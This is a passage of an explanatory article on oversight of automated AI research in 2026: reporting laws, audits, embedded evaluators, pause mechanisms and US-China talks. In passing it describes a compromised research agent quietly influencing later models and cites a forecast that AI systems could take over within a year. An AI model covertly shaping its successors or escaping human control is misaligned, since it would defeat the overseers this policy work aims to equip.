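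Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could check a company's account of its internal models against its records. Neither California nor New York requires such a check. But the AI Futures Project expects a company to prefer AI researchers to human ones during 2027, and OpenAI wants its automated researcher by March 2028. If either timeline holds, the automation of AI research would already be well under way by the first audits.

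| Rule | What companies report | To whom | By when | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large models, risk assessments, serious incidents | European Commission and its AI Office | Two weeks for a new model; incidents without undue delay | Mostly outside |
| California SB 53 | Risk from internal use, critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services; the framework is public | Every three months; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | Covered, without set indicators |
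| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, incidents | Department of Financial Services; the framework is public | From January 2027; 72 hours for incidents | Partly covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audits | Auditors | From 2028 | Depends on what auditors examine |
| White House accord | Internal controls, checked by an outside auditor | The company's board, and whoever it tells | No legal deadline | Depends on the company |

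The state laws may not last in their current form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes it as a weaker bill similar to the FRONTIER Act, another proposal. In late November senators were still calling for action.

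### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment, but no court could enforce it.

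An auditor hired by a company normally reports to its board, so the government and the public would learn only what the board passed on. The accord could still be useful inside the companies, because a director who has received an auditor's written warning finds it harder to claim ignorance later, and shareholders can sue over warnings that a board ignored.

### Classified programmes

None of these rules would cover a classified takeoff. California excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a contractor could not show secret work to a state official anyway. The accord covers companies but does not bind the Pentagon.

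Congress has more access. Federal law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a special access programme, the most closely guarded kind, and to report on existing ones each year. The defence secretary can restrict some details to the committees' senior members. Annual reports are too slow for a takeoff that lasts weeks, and a programme that began as ordinary software development might not trigger a new notice when it accelerated. The defence authorisation act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to form a committee on AI that could match or exceed human abilities, with a report to Congress due in early 2027. When that report arrives, lawmakers could ask whether any military programme uses AI to build its own successor.

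### What companies tell investors

Some of the autumn's most revealing statements came through rules unrelated to AI safety. Companies are liable for materially false statements in a prospectus, which is presumably why Anthropic amended its own to warn that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called this a "highly scary sentence" to put in a prospectus. According to *2027*, a post on a personal blog, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and that he expected more acceleration over the next twelve months.

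OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so it makes no such filings. According to the same post, OpenAI rated its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement in a technical document of 17 November. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reached that level if it helped every researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

Disclosures to investors cover AI models that the public has never used, which the AI Act mostly does not cover. But a company only has to disclose what would matter to investors, and a danger mainly to other people might not qualify.

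### What researchers want companies to report

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting of how much research AI does, how much compute it uses for experiments it directs, or how many improvements come from its ideas. It also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Part of the paper's concern is security, because a research agent inside a laboratory has an insider's access to code, data and models, and someone who compromised it could quietly influence later models.

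Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. To estimate how likely an explosion is, officials would need to know how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists lacked this information when they tried to calculate the strength of the loop. To detect the start of an explosion, officials would track the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms become more efficient. To judge whether people are still in control, they would ask how a company decides to widen internal use of a model, where AI influences important research decisions, who supervises the AI and what has gone wrong.

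The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They signed in a personal capacity, as the Greek technology site InfoCom notes, so their employers have not endorsed the proposals. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper.

Companies would first have to agree on what counts as "recursive self-improvement". Some use the term for any contribution AI makes to its own development and others only for fully autonomous work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Every frontier developer has met the broad definition for years, but a company could avoid reporting under the narrow one by having one person approve whatever the AI proposed.

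Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI published figures for how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using the measure to pace progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A company can publish this figure without disclosing how it achieved it. But perplexity leaves out the later training that has produced many recent gains, so a company could speed up considerably while its perplexity hardly changed. Figures from two companies are also comparable only if both test their models on the same text.

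### Evaluators inside the company

Outside experts who work within a company can check what it reports. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to host such experts, and compare the idea with two existing US systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at large banks. These inspectors and examiners work for agencies with legal powers over the companies.

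Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI said it would do the same. METR's review of Anthropic, which began a month before Anthropic's promise, is the best example of what such access can achieve. But METR could not test the unreleased models or publish much of its evidence. Its review finished at the end of October, so it would have missed any change in November. According to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI had "somewhat embedded evaluators" by 19 November.

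A permanent evaluator with direct access to internal models would close most of these gaps. The evaluator would also need the right to warn a government without the company's consent, as nuclear inspectors and bank examiners can, so that companies could not delay a warning by arguing about trade secrets.

Even permanent inspectors can fail. Examiners from several agencies worked inside America's largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. Inspectors who spend years in one company may come to share its assumptions, so agencies often rotate them. Good AI evaluators would be harder to rotate, because few people can do the work and AI companies would like to hire them.

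Embedded evaluators could also work in classified programmes if they had security clearances. Government testers would probably find this easier than a non-profit would, but the administration would then be checking its own project.

### Who could interrupt it

None of the laws above gives an agency a clear power to halt research on an internal model. A US president might find emergency powers to do it, but officials would have to work out how while the takeoff was under way. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare in advance and act when the evidence calls for it. They suggest conditions for a company to continue, such as having a working system to monitor its automated research, or a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Dangerous tests would run on networks with no outside connection.

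They also want data centre operators to agree on procedures for pausing specific research. An operator can see how much power and how many chips a customer uses, but it would struggle to tell a million AIs doing research from a million people using a chatbot, because in both cases the machines are mostly running a finished model. SpaceX and Google own many of the machines they use, so they could ignore an outside operator's refusal more easily than Anthropic could. An operator might also hesitate to cut off a customer that pays it billions of dollars a month.

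Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Such a pause would not require anyone to spot the first weeks of a takeoff, but governments would have to act on a forecast, and even people who accept the danger disagree about the timing.

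### Washington and Beijing

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responds to their letter with 23 "low-regret" recommendations, meaning steps worth taking even if no intelligence explosion comes. An option to slow down is easier to agree on than a slowdown itself, but governments would still need a way to confirm that others had slowed too.

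After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. In a takeoff, a government could use the incident channel to explain that a runaway system was an accident before its rival mistook it for an attack. The September announcement set no limit on what either country may build.

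Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, according to InfoCom. A deal between two governments might be easier for him to accept, because no international body would have authority over American companies.

The two governments would have to check each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. If one method failed or a state defeated it, the others might still reveal a violation. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and engineers would have to test whether they could withstand a state determined to cheat. A secret project on undeclared hardware would be the hardest to find.

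### The case against more reporting and limits

Companies fear that their reports would help competitors, and Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's findings. A government file containing every company's most sensitive figures would also attract spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. Officials could reduce the risk by collecting only results, such as the speed of progress, and leaving the methods with auditors on the company's premises. Some risk would remain, because competitors who learn from a figure that a rival's approach has worked might look for it themselves.

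Limits in one country might mainly help another. If a rule halved the pace of American companies, a foreign competitor four months behind that kept its speed would catch up in eight months. This objection is much weaker against reporting requirements, which take some staff time but do not slow the research. It is also not obvious that China would race ahead unchecked. The writer Dan Wang expects Beijing to come down hard on AI, according to Mowshowitz's late November newsletter.

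A ban on using AI to improve AI would also stop work that makes AI safer. Developers use AI to watch other agents, find security flaws and study what happens inside models. Dawn Song, a co-author of Chan's paper who works at Meta, told reporters that people can no longer monitor agents well enough without AI, InfoCom reports. A narrower law could allow this work but forbid companies to let AI plan and build its successor without real human control. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as real control. Someone who approves hundreds of changes an hour on an AI's recommendation has little control over them.

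Governments could also misuse the power to slow companies down. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let officials hold back every developer except a favourite. A federal judge has already found that the Pentagon punished Anthropic illegally, though an appeals court upheld a related measure under another law. Reporting rules that apply to every company above a published threshold leave less room for favouritism than requiring case-by-case permission to continue, but they give officials less power to stop a takeoff once they see it.
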